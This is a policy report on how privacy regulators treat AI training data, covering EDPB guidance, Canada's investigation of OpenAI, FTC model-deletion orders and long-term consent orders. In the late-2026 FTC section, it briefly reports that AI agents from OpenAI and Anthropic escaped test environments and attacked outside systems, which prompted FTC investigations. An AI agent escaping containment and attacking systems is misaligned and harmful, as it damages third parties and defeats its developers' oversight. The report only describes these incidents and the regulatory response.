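| Should people be able to opt out? | Broad agreement, though the EDPB implies it is essential and Spain's authority calls it best practice |
| Would people expect their data to be used? | Partial agreement that they expect it less from a company they have never dealt with. France's authority thinks mass scraping typically fails this test |
| Is consent realistic? | The UK's and the EU institutions' regulators doubt it. Singapore treats it as the default in principle. Australia insists on it for sensitive data, including photographs |
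| Is web scraping necessary, and how much data is too much? | Least agreement, with no benchmarks |

The UK's ICO first suggested that developers had few practical alternatives to scraping, but later required them to justify the practice.

Li and colleagues warn that legitimate interest could become "little more than a formality", and their comparison supports this. Regulators agree most on the opt-out, which is easy to provide and leaves most of the training data in place because few people use it. They agree least on how much data a developer may collect, and they rarely penalize anyone for collecting too much. A company that trains one model for the whole world can therefore add an opt-out form and choose the most convenient interpretation of the other requirements.

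The most precise requirement in the comparison came from an enforcement action, in which Brazil's authority made Meta cut the number of clicks needed to object from eight to three. Compliance with that requirement is easy to check, whereas lawyers can dispute the meaning of "strictly necessary" for years.

### Has guidance alone changed a developer's plans?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a major developer abandoning or redesigning a model purely because of published guidance. In the closest cases, a regulator had also contacted the company. LinkedIn suspended AI training on UK users' data in September 2024, but only after the ICO had raised concerns with it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Data protection interventions put Europe at AI crossroads*. Meta revised its training plan after Opinion 28/2024, but also after a pause that the DPC had requested. Companies have signed the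 EU's code of practice for AI models, but that code helps them comply with a binding law.

Privacy policies offer a little more evidence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI developers' policies still use the GDPR's terminology but show only faint traces of the EU's newer AI Act. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly. But the GDPR is a law with large fines, so this supports binding rules. The finding also concerns what companies write, which they can change without changing what they train on.

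The lack of a clear case is weaker evidence than it may appear, because companies rarely announce that they dropped a plan after their lawyers read new guidelines. If guidance works well, the offending product is never built and there is nothing to document. Guidance may also matter mostly because it helps regulators negotiate. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) reported that, when the EDPB issued the Opinion, commissioner Dale Sunderland predicted it would help the DPC's talks with companies before they launched new models. A DPC official who asks for an opt-out can now point to a position shared by every data protection authority in the EU. That probably helps, but any resulting change would also be partly due to the DPC's power to go to court.

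### Did guidance legitimize what developers were already doing?

OpenAI, Google and others had scraped the web for years before regulators settled on a legal basis for it. In spring 2023, Italy's Garante initially held that OpenAI had no proper basis. By the end of 2024, law firms could tell their clients that legitimate interest was available. Wilson Sonsini read the EDPB's Opinion as confirming this and noted that it gave examples of safeguards without prescribing any. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues write in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies were pleased with the confirmation but had hoped for more practical answers.

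Campaigners disliked the same vagueness even more. *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), from the digital rights network EDRi, argued that the Opinion's ambiguities could leave room for regulatory evasion. The EDPB would reply that it approved no actual model, and that a developer with poor safeguards still fails the test. Both are right, but the practical effect favored developers. The argument moved from whether they could train on strangers' data to which precautions they should take, and companies can negotiate precautions much more easily.

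The appeal to reasonable expectations is also somewhat circular, because a developer that scraped early and kept going helped to create the expectations it now relies on. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB observes that people may now be aware that others collect and reuse what they publish online, which can count in a developer's favor. People know this largely because developers did it without asking. The EDPB limits this effect by adding that nobody can be assumed to expect every use by every company.

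The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would write the position into the GDPR through a new Article 88c, which would state expressly that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI training. Developers would still have to weigh their interests against other people's and give people an unconditional right to object. According to Slaughter and May, the package would also create an explicit legal basis for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite precautions.

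The proposal was contentious from the start. Estonia, France, Austria and Slovenia opposed changes to the GDPR, while Germany wanted broader exemptions for AI training than the Commission had offered, PPC Land reports. The European Parliament had still not settled its position, so the proposal was not yet law. Developers began training AI on personal data without clear permission, and regulators later accepted the practice conditionally. If the proposal passes, the practice will also be written into the statute, about four years after ChatGPT's launch or a little later.

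### What a survey of engineers can tell us

Law and guidance can change practice only if they reach the people who build systems. In *From Regulation to Engineering*, Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026) surveyed 156 US developers of information systems about how the GDPR affected their work. The article appeared in October 2026, but the developers answered between March and June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. About 60% of them worked for organizations that operated only in North America.

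The survey used sets of questions answered on a five-point scale to measure how important developers thought the GDPR was, whether their employer seemed to take privacy seriously (its "privacy climate"), their own attitudes to privacy, and how often they used practices such as restricting access to personal data. Ayalon and colleagues used structural equation modeling, a statistical method that estimates several relationships at once, to test how these four measures were connected.

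| Relationship | Standardized coefficient |
|---|---|
| GDPR's importance → practices | 0.695 |
| GDPR's importance → privacy climate | 0.456 |
| Privacy climate → attitudes | 0.414 |
| Attitudes → practices | 0.353 |
| GDPR's importance → attitudes | 0.135 (not significant) |
| Privacy climate → practices | 0.019 (not significant) |

The first coefficient means that developers who scored one standard deviation higher on the GDPR's importance scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on privacy practices, other things being equal. Ayalon and colleagues put more emphasis on an indirect route, in which the law affects the employer's climate, the climate affects attitudes, and attitudes affect practices. The size of that route is the product of its three steps:

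0.456 × 0.414 × 0.353 ≈ 0.067

This is statistically significant but only about a tenth the size of the direct association. So the survey gives more support to the explanation that developers who think a law matters try to follow it than to the idea that the law changes their values through workplace culture.

The survey can't establish either explanation as a cause. The developers answered all the questions at once, so nobody knows which came first. An engineer who already cared about privacy may have rated the GDPR as important and used good practices even if the law changed nothing. People also tend to describe their own work generously, and rating a law as important doesn't mean that it applies to them. A study that followed teams before and after a new rule, and compared them with similar teams the rule didn't cover, would be far more convincing.

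43% of the developers said they occasionally or often collected as much personal data as possible in case they needed it later. Ayalon and colleagues left this question out of their final model because it described an anti-privacy practice and the model fitted better without it. The strong link between the GDPR and good practice therefore doesn't cover this habit, which is the one most like building an AI training set.

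Other research they cite is less encouraging about whether information alone changes practice. In a laboratory study, Horstmann and colleagues asked 30 professional developers to build GDPR-compliant features. Most of what the developers built did not comply, even though they had explicit privacy reminders and access to an expert. Prybylo and colleagues surveyed 362 members of software teams in 23 countries and found that company culture shaped privacy practices more than local law did. Engineers seem to need someone to translate legal principles into technical tasks, and guidance that repeats the principles doesn't do that.

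### Canada investigates OpenAI

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation of ChatGPT in spring 2023, and the regulators of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta soon joined. They published their findings on 6 May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used when the investigation began.

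The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose but objected to how OpenAI had done it. Nearly all the data for the first stage of training came from the open web, including social media and discussion forums, and OpenAI had done too little to keep out sensitive information such as people's health conditions and political views. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators rejected OpenAI's reliance on implied consent, because people who posted on a forum years earlier could not have expected a company to train a chatbot on their words. They also found that OpenAI had never tested how accurate ChatGPT was about individuals before releasing it. All four regulators faulted OpenAI's procedures for access, correction and deletion, and its lack of a finished policy on how long to keep data.

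OpenAI generally disagreed, maintaining that its existing practices and explanations complied with Canadian law in most respects. But it negotiated at length and told the regulators about several measures it had introduced during the investigation.

The most important measure was a filter that detects and masks personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in web data and licensed data before training. OpenAI also uses it on the user chats that it selects for later training. Because the filter changes the training data itself, it goes further than anything OpenAI did to get ChatGPT back online in Italy. It is also a big change of position, since OpenAI told the Garante in 2023 that it could not exclude personal information in advance.

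The filter's effect is harder to judge. The regulators concluded that it significantly reduces the private and sensitive information used in training, but their overview gives no figure for how much it misses. Masking names also doesn't always hide who someone is, since a post about "the only vet in" a named village still identifies the vet.

OpenAI had also retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and it did not use either as a base for its current models. The federal commissioner considered that this ended the overbroad use of data. The regulators should not get credit for the retirements, though, because OpenAI replaced both models in ChatGPT with newer ones that were better or cheaper to run, as developers routinely do. GPT-4 had been gone for a year by the time the regulators published their findings.

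Further talks produced a list of dated commitments:

| Due | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | A blog post in English and French about its privacy practices, promoted in Canadian media |
| 6 August 2026 | A fuller explanation of its training sources, and a notice telling people who use ChatGPT without signing in that it may train on their chats |
| 6 November 2026 | Clearer data exports, a report on the controls that keep retired datasets out of model development, and a test of a measure to stop models revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' children and other minor relatives |
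| Every quarter until it has met them all | A report to the regulators, with evidence |

All the deadlines had passed by December 2026, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had met every one. Anyone can look for the notice on the signed-out version of ChatGPT, but only OpenAI can directly see the controls on retired datasets. The regulators learn about those controls through OpenAI's reports, which they did not promise to publish.

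### Why three regulators left consent unresolved

The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved". His office reads the federal law flexibly, balancing privacy against companies' need to use information. It took into account the filter, the retired models and the public's greater familiarity with AI, which makes training on web data less surprising than it was in 2022. The last point is the same circular argument about expectations that the EDPB partly accepts.

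The laws of British Columbia and Alberta are more specific about consent and gave their regulators less discretion. Both regulators concluded that OpenAI's models depend on scraped data for which it "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent". Neither the present kind of filter nor a better privacy notice would solve that. Québec's regulator also left unresolved the issues of consent and how long OpenAI keeps data. It found that OpenAI had not adequately documented how it informed people or obtained their consent where necessary, and that the setting that allows training on users' chats should have been off by default.

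Two regulators believe that OpenAI's models break their law in a way that OpenAI can't fix, yet ChatGPT remains available in both provinces. The regulators chose to join the recommendations and monitor the results. That may be realistic, since the alternative was to try to remove one of the world's most popular services from two provinces. But it sends other developers an odd message about what the consent rule means in practice.

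### What moved OpenAI?

Dufresne can't issue a binding order or impose a fine. If a company refuses his recommendations, he can publish his findings and ask the Federal Court to act. His counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Québec can issue orders, and since September 2023 Québec's regulator has also been able to impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. In 2021, after Clearview AI rejected recommendations from the same four offices, the three provincial regulators ordered it to stop collecting images of their residents. Because of these provincial powers, OpenAI could not be sure that its case would end without a penalty, although it did.

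Regulators outside Canada were also putting pressure on OpenAI. Italy had suspended ChatGPT before the Canadian investigation was properly under way, and several other European authorities were asking about the same training data. OpenAI trains its models for the whole world, so a filter built to satisfy one regulator helps satisfy the others. Business customers may also have wanted such a filter, because a model that repeats strangers' phone numbers is a liability for whoever uses it.

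The Canadian regulators' influence is easiest to see in the smallest changes. OpenAI very likely would not have promoted a bilingual blog post in the Canadian media without them, and the dated commitments came directly from the talks. The filter matters much more, but the case for crediting Canada with it is much weaker, because OpenAI described it as already in place when it responded to the regulators' preliminary report. The investigation probably gave OpenAI another reason to build the filter and a deadline for explaining it. In a news release, *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2026), Dufresne's office credits its recommendations with improving protection for Canadians. This seems right about the commitments, but the recommendations may not have led to the filter.

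### The case for binding powers

In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (2026), Dufresne argued that the case showed the need to modernize Canada's privacy laws. He did not mention orders or fines, but he had supported both when Parliament considered a privacy bill that lapsed in January 2025. The argument for them is that a company has more reason to settle early when the regulator can act without going to court, and that the regulator can then enforce the agreement.

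OpenAI cooperated, and the commissioner obtained a good deal without such powers, but this took three years and involved provincial regulators with stronger powers. Facebook is a better test of what happens when a company merely agrees to a federal recommendation. In 2009, Facebook promised to restrict outside apps. Ten years later, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the commissioner found the company's controls still inadequate. Facebook rejected the finding, the commissioner sued, and the Federal Court of Appeal ruled against the company in September 2024.

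OpenAI's commitments are more specific than Facebook's were, and the quarterly reports should reveal a missed deadline much sooner. But OpenAI listed the filter as already done, not as a dated commitment, and its duty to report ends once it has met the dated commitments. Dufresne has said his office will keep monitoring the company. If OpenAI later weakened the filter because it made a new model less capable, the commissioner would have to find out and then persuade OpenAI or a court again.

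## What have US orders to delete algorithms achieved?

The FTC has ordered some companies to delete models they had already built. This goes further than the filter OpenAI described to Canada's regulators, which keeps some personal data out of OpenAI's future models. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Christina Lee, 2025) counts at least ten such orders since 2019. No frontier developer appears to have received one, and most of the companies that did were not selling AI.

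### What does an order require?

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum is a good guide to the remedy because several later orders closely follow its terms.

The company had to delete all "affected work product", which meant "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from users of Ever, its photo app. Biometric information includes any photo that shows an identifiable person's face. Because the order says "in part" and sets no minimum share, the company would have to delete even a model trained on a million licensed photos and one Ever user's selfie.

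Everalbum had three deadlines, which ran from the date of the order:

- 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- 90 days to delete face embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of a face, unless the user had expressly agreed to them.
- 90 days to delete the affected work product. Users' consent made no difference here.

For each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that the deletion was complete. It could keep material that a court or another law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but it had to describe what it was keeping and why, and delete the material within 30 days of the reason ceasing to apply.

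The order names no outside auditor, so the company checks its own work first. The FTC can then demand records and further sworn reports within ten days, interview employees who are willing to talk, and send staff posing as customers. Everalbum also had to file a detailed compliance report after a year. These powers last as long as the order, at least 20 years, and each violation can lead to a civil penalty, which is a serious threat to a company that lies. But an inspector who finds no model on the company's servers can't rule out a copy on someone's laptop.

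### Seven cases

The violations varied much more than the remedy did. Lee describes most of the orders in detail.

| Case | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | What became of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | A Facebook app promised not to collect identifiable information, then took users' Facebook IDs | The data, and any algorithms or equations that came from it | It had shut down before the FTC filed its complaint |
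| Everalbum, 2021 | It implied that facial recognition was off unless users turned it on, when most could not turn it off | Deactivated users' photos, face embeddings made without consent, and models built from users' faces | It continued as Paravision, a facial recognition company |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected children's data without proper notice to parents or their consent | Data collected without consent, and models built from children's data | WW, formerly Weight Watchers, kept operating |
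| Edmodo, 2023 | An education platform collected children's data without notice to parents or their consent | Improperly collected data, and models built from it | It had already stopped operating in the US |
| Ring, 2023 | It sold cameras as secure while employees and contractors could watch customers' videos | Recordings and face embeddings from before March 2018, and models built from them | It kept operating as part of Amazon |
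| Rite Aid, announced December 2023 | It used facial recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards against false matches | Shoppers' images, and any data or models derived from them | It was in bankruptcy at the time and closed its last stores in 2025 |
| Avast, 2024 | It sold antivirus customers' browsing data after promising to protect them from tracking | Data passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and algorithms derived from it | Avast kept operating, but had closed Jumpshot in 2020 |

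The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, differs from the others because the FTC objected to how the company used the images and did not allege that it had collected them unlawfully. Store staff had acted on alerts from a system that nobody had tested for accuracy. In one case, they stopped a Black woman after the system matched her to an entry for "a white lady with blonde hair". Rite Aid had to stop using facial recognition for five years and tell anyone who had received the images to delete them, along with any models built from them. However, the order did not require either of the two vendors that had sold Rite Aid the recognition systems to delete the model that had made the false matches.

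### Did the orders change anything?

Everalbum is the best test, because facial recognition had become its whole business. The company closed the Ever app in August 2020 and said that the next month it released a new recognition model that used no data from Ever's users. It had therefore replaced the models it would have to delete by the time the FTC announced the settlement in January 2021, and it went on selling facial recognition under its new name.

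The order may still be partly responsible for the new model, since the FTC had been investigating and a company that expects to lose a model has good reason to build another. If the company's account is accurate, its customers now use a product built without those photos, which is a more fundamental change than any OpenAI made for the Garante. But Everalbum could do this because it could get other photos of faces and its models were small enough to rebuild quickly.

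In several of the other cases, there may have been no model to delete. Lee points out that after Everalbum the FTC began using the remedy even where it had not alleged that the company trained anything on the data, and doubts whether Rite Aid had built any models of its own. The number of deleted models therefore can't be inferred from the ten orders. For a weight-loss company or a pharmacy chain, the clause may have been a precaution that required almost no action.

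There is no public evidence that the FTC, or anyone else, independently verified a deletion. The FTC does not routinely publish the companies' sworn statements and may have made checks that it never announced, so the lack of evidence does not show that any company failed to comply. Outsiders, however, have only the company's word, backed by the risk of a perjury charge.

Evidence that the orders affected other companies is weaker still. There seems to be no documented case of a company changing how it gathered training data because of them. After one of the orders, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues predicted in *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI* that regulators "will not shy away" from scrapping models. The FTC did order more deletions, but a law firm's warning to its clients doesn't show that the clients changed their practices. Some companies probably started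 keeping better records of which data went into which model, since this would take little effort, and they would not have announced it.

The orders influenced other enforcers. When Texas sued Meta in 2022 over facial recognition on Facebook, it asked the court to make Meta destroy any neural network trained on biometric data unlawfully captured from Texans. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024 and did not have to delete a model. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment service Alipay to destroy a model that predicted who would run short of money. The regulator found that Alipay had built the model using data on about 40 million KakaoPay users, which it had received without proper consent.

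### The argument for deletion

Two FTC commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, made the main case for the remedy. Chopra objected that companies had been giving up the data while keeping what they had learned from it. According to JOLT Digest, he called the Everalbum order an "important course correction" after settlements with Google and Facebook that let both companies keep their algorithms.

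The FTC had long made companies that deceived their customers hand over the proceeds. In a passage that Weil (2021) quotes, Slaughter argued that the same principle should apply when a company deceives people to get their data. If the company profits from a model trained on people's photos, deleting only the photos leaves it with most of what it gained.

In the earlier inequality, a fine raises the sanction, S, while deletion lowers the gain, G. Deletion is attractive because the regulator does not need to put a price on the harm, which is hard to do in privacy cases. But it removes only future gains, so a company that earned money from the model for three years keeps that money.

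The FTC also had fewer alternatives. Law professor Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the two main academic articles on the subject for the online law journal Jotwell, suggests that the commissioners may have been building a replacement for the FTC's power to recover money, which it lost in *AMG* in April 2021. This can't explain the first two orders, which the FTC had already negotiated or issued by then, but it could plausibly explain the rapid growth afterwards.

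One of those articles, Daniel Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy*, argues that the remedy is probably still available after *AMG*. Wilf-Townsend prefers the term "model deletion" because the order governs a company's future conduct, whereas disgorgement takes back past profits. A court could therefore treat deletion as an ordinary injunction. No company has tested this, since every order in Lee's account came from a settlement except the one against Cambridge Analytica, which the company did not contest.

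### Why are large general models harder to delete?

Everalbum trained its models on photos of faces to do one job, whereas a large language model learns many jobs from trillions of words taken from web archives, licensed collections, books, code and users' chats. If a regulator finds that one of those sources was unlawful, every later version of the model probably contains some trace of it. This is difficult to prove from outside, so a regulator would need the developer's own records. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that tests for whether a model had trained on a particular text barely beat guessing in most settings.

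Copies of a model, and other models trained on its output, raise a harder legal question. Developers use a large model's answers to train smaller models and its successor. The Everalbum definition covers models developed "using" people's biometric information, but a model trained only on another model's answers was arguably not developed using the original data. The Cambridge Analytica order was broader. It covered anything that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data (quoted in Mintz, 2024), which, read literally, could include most of what a developer builds for years afterwards. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), thousands of other people may also have copies, which an order against the developer won't remove.

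Partial removal would solve much of this if it worked reliably. "Unlearning" methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. They can stop it from repeating a person's address, but further training sometimes brings the information back. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes another approach, in which the developer divides its data into portions and trains a separate model on each, so that it has to retrain only one of them after a deletion request. But the developer must plan this from the start, and a group of small models is usually worse than one large model trained on everything. Removing the data and training the whole model again is still the most dependable method.

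Deleting a model can also disrupt customers who have built products on it. A hospital's software supplier, for example, may have used the model without knowing about the disputed data. If the model is deleted after 90 days, the supplier has to switch to another one, repeat its testing and perhaps explain to the hospital why the product's answers have changed. Nobody outside Everalbum's own customers had this problem in 2021.

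### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion words and a regulator finds that it obtained 10 billion of them, or 0.1%, unlawfully. All the figures here are hypothetical:

- Training the model again without those words would cost $500 million and take five months.
- The model earns a profit of $200 million a month and has 15 months of useful life, for a total of $3 billion.
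- The unlawful words are about as valuable as any others, so they account for 0.1% of that profit, or $3 million.

Retraining takes the developer five months. If the order arrives soon after launch and gives the usual 90 days to comply, the developer has no model for the last two of those months.

| Remedy | Retraining or fine | Lost profit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days and retrain | $500 million | $400 million | $900 million |
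| Retrain first, then delete the old model | $500 million | None | $500 million |
| Fine equal to the gain | $3 million | None | $3 million |

Deletion costs the developer 300 times what it gained, and some of the $400 million loss would be matched by losses to customers who had done nothing wrong. That looks disproportionate, but the small fine is no better, because if regulators catch only one in ten such violations, a $3 million fine has an expected cost of $300,000 and the developer can still expect to profit from breaking the law. The fine would have to reach $30 million to cancel out the gain. Deletion would deter the developer even if the chance of being caught were only one in 300.

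So a fine of $30 million would deter this violation at a thirtieth of the cost of deletion. Unfortunately, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense under Section 5. It can negotiate for deletion, though, which is one reason to be careful about criticizing it for choosing a blunt tool.

The middle option seems the most sensible for a large model. It eventually removes the data without interrupting service to customers, but it leaves the old model in use for five more months. A regulator could make this option much cheaper by requiring the developer to leave the data out of the next model it already planned to train. That would be a poor remedy if the old model was revealing people's medical records in the meantime.

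Timing could matter more than any of these choices. Everalbum introduced its facial recognition feature in February 2017, and the order became final in May 2021. A language model would normally be obsolete after that long. In the example, deleting the model could cost the developer $900 million if the regulator acted quickly, but it would cost nothing if the order arrived after the 15 months, unless the order also covered the model's successors.

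### Is deletion proportionate?

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a small amount of unlawful data is enough for the agency to order the whole model deleted. Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC does not have to show that the data made the model valuable. The paper argues that neither the law nor the logic of disgorgement would support deleting leading language models, because any one unlawful source contributes too little to them.

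The proposed alternative test starts with how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is appropriate. If not, a court could still order deletion after considering how blameworthy the company was, who would suffer from the order, and whether filtering, fine-tuning or unlearning would be enough. The developer in the example would easily pass the first part of the test, but it might fail the second if it had knowingly bought stolen medical records and could not stop the model from repeating them.

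Kaminski replies that arguments about value could destroy one of the remedy's main advantages, which is that nobody has to calculate anything. The objection is strong, because the example assumed that every word was equally valuable. In practice, 10 billion words of medical records might teach a model something it could learn nowhere else, while 10 billion words of duplicated forum posts might teach it nothing. The only exact way to measure the data's value would be to retrain the model without it, at a cost of $500 million. But developers do estimate the value of data by training much smaller models, so a court could get a rough estimate, which would probably be enough to distinguish a case like Everalbum's from one involving a chatbot.

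Lee addresses the problem of fit by distinguishing two remedies that both involve deleting a model. In the first, the regulator orders a model deleted because the company obtained the training data unlawfully. This remedy rests on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. If an embezzler invests $100,000 of an employer's money in a property that rises to $150,000, the employer can claim the whole property. Courts apply this principle with careful tracing rules. For example, prosecutors normally can't use evidence from an illegal search unless they would inevitably have found it anyway. By analogy, a language model's developer could argue that it would have built almost exactly the same model without the disputed data.

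In the second, the regulator orders a model deleted because its use is harming people, even if the company trained it lawfully. Lee compares this to a product recall. Recalls range from a warning label or a minor repair to a halt in production and refunds, so the regulator can choose a step that fits the hazard, but deletion offers no such range. Lee also argues that deletion often misses the company at fault, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third use it badly. In Rite Aid's case, the misuse happened in its stores, but the recognition software belonged to its vendors.

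Lee reasonably accepts that deletion may be justified where the offense is egregious or the potential harm is great. Slaughter and Chopra's argument works well for a company like Everalbum or Alipay, whose model got its value from the data in question. It is much weaker for a general model, little of whose training data was unlawfully obtained, where regulators would probably never dare to apply a strict rule.

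### The FTC's position in late 2026

No frontier developer appears to have faced a deletion order by December 2026. Ring comes closest, because its owner, Amazon, also trains large models, but that order covered only Ring's old recordings and what Ring had built from them. Private lawsuits have not achieved more. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

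The FTC began investigating OpenAI in July 2023, when it sent the company a 20-page demand for documents. The agency asked about false statements ChatGPT had made about people and the data leak that had led to the Italian suspension. More than three years later, there was no sign of a public complaint or settlement. The FTC can close an investigation without telling anyone, so this investigation may have ended quietly or become part of a newer one.

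The FTC's policy changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy, the first result was the reversal of an order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. The order, issued in December 2024, had banned Rytr from offering a service that generated customer reviews. The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to set it aside on 22 December 2025.

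The reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* mostly concerns who is responsible for misuse. A supplier can be liable if it writes the deceptive material itself, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product illegally. The original complaint showed that some of Rytr's users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any fraud. The agency also noted that a customer could use the tool honestly to draft a review of something they had bought. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and chaired the agency by the time of the order, had argued that the FTC's theory would make the makers of pencils and printers equally liable.

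This is a respectable legal argument, but a ban on one company's review generator probably wasn't much of a burden on AI innovation. The order did not require Rytr to delete a model, so its reversal provides little direct evidence about deletion. It does show how easily a new majority can undo a ban, since this one lasted about a year. Deletion is more durable because a later commission can't restore the model by canceling the order.

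The FTC has also become less enthusiastic about the remedy. Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). Law360 reported that he kept all options on the table but said "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". On the same day, the agency settled with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match over allegations that OkCupid had shared users' photos and locations with an unrelated company (FTC case summary). The agency still orders companies to delete data they no longer need, as Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) shows.

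In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with state AI laws such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. If the FTC adopts the statement, a developer could face a federal complaint for obeying a state law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

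The FTC's hands-off approach to developers ended during the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems, and on 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating both companies and others. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the investigation began that summer. A few days before the FTC's confirmation, Ferguson had said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan interprets this as a warning that developers will be held responsible for what their agents do. This does not necessarily conflict with the Rytr decision, because Rytr's customers would have been misusing its product, whereas the developers were running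 these agents themselves.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands of more than 50 pages each. According to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and the agency plans to make senior executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

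The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be checking whether the companies kept their promises about safety. If they did not, that would be an ordinary deception case, which would usually end in a consent order on testing, security and public claims. Deleting a model because its agents broke into other systems would be a recall in Lee's sense, which the FTC has never ordered. The FTC would have to explain why a narrower step, such as keeping the model off the internet until the developer had fixed it, was not enough.

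## Do long-term consent orders change how companies work?

If the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic ends in a settlement, the companies will probably sign consent orders that could bind them into the 2040s. Google, Facebook and Twitter have been under similar orders since 2011 or 2012. The FTC later accused all three of breaking them. In two of those cases, an outside assessor had already approved the company's privacy controls.

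### What does an order require?

Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, reviewed 154 of the agency's privacy cases, nearly all of which ended in settlements. In 86 of them, the order contained duties lasting 20 years. An order normally bans the conduct that led to the complaint, and large companies usually accept further duties:

- They run a privacy or security program. Google had to identify risks in new and existing products, train employees, put someone in charge and evaluate its safeguards regularly.
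- They hire an independent professional to assess the program every two years.
- They keep records, file compliance reports, and tell the FTC about mergers and other changes that could affect compliance.
- They face a civil penalty for each violation.

Some duties in a consent order end earlier than others. FrostWire, a file-sharing company, had to report to the FTC for three years and keep records for six. Twitter's 2011 order banned it for 20 years from misleading users but required assessments for only ten.

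The company decides most of what goes into the program. Google's program had to be "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and safeguards typically have to suit the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. This lets a company adapt the program to new products, but it makes it hard to prove that a weak program breaks the order. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order demanded reasonable security without specifying what LabMD had to do. The FTC has written more detailed security orders since then.

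### Google and the Safari cookies

Google's order followed the 2010 launch of Buzz, a social network built into Gmail. The FTC alleged that Google had used Gmail users' private information for Buzz after promising to use it only for email. The order became final in October 2011. It banned further false statements about privacy and, according to the FTC, required outside audits every two years for 20 years.

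In October 2010, five months before the FTC announced the settlement, Google put one director in charge of privacy across engineering and product management. The order had little to do with that appointment, but it made the privacy program harder to abandon once the scandal had passed.

The FTC soon accused Google of breaking the order. Apple's Safari browser blocked most advertising cookies, the small files that let a company recognize a browser on different websites, and Google told Safari users that they could rely on this default setting. In February 2012 Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, showed that Google was getting around the block. The FTC alleged that Google had misled users about their control over their data, and had falsely claimed to follow an industry code that required it to disclose how it collected data.

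Google denied breaking the order but agreed to pay $22.5 million, about five hours of its 2011 revenue. This was the largest penalty the FTC had obtained at the time for violating one of its orders. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, told the court that the maximum legal penalty would exceed $3 billion even if only 0.1% of Safari users had seen the false statement. Consumer Watchdog also objected that Google could keep the data it had gathered.

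Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both objections in her *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment*. She noted that the FTC had not alleged that consumers lost money or that the cookies earned Google much. The FTC and Google also told her that the data was old and no longer reliably linked to individuals. Courts defer to the agency in such cases, so her approval is not evidence that $22.5 million was enough to deter Google.

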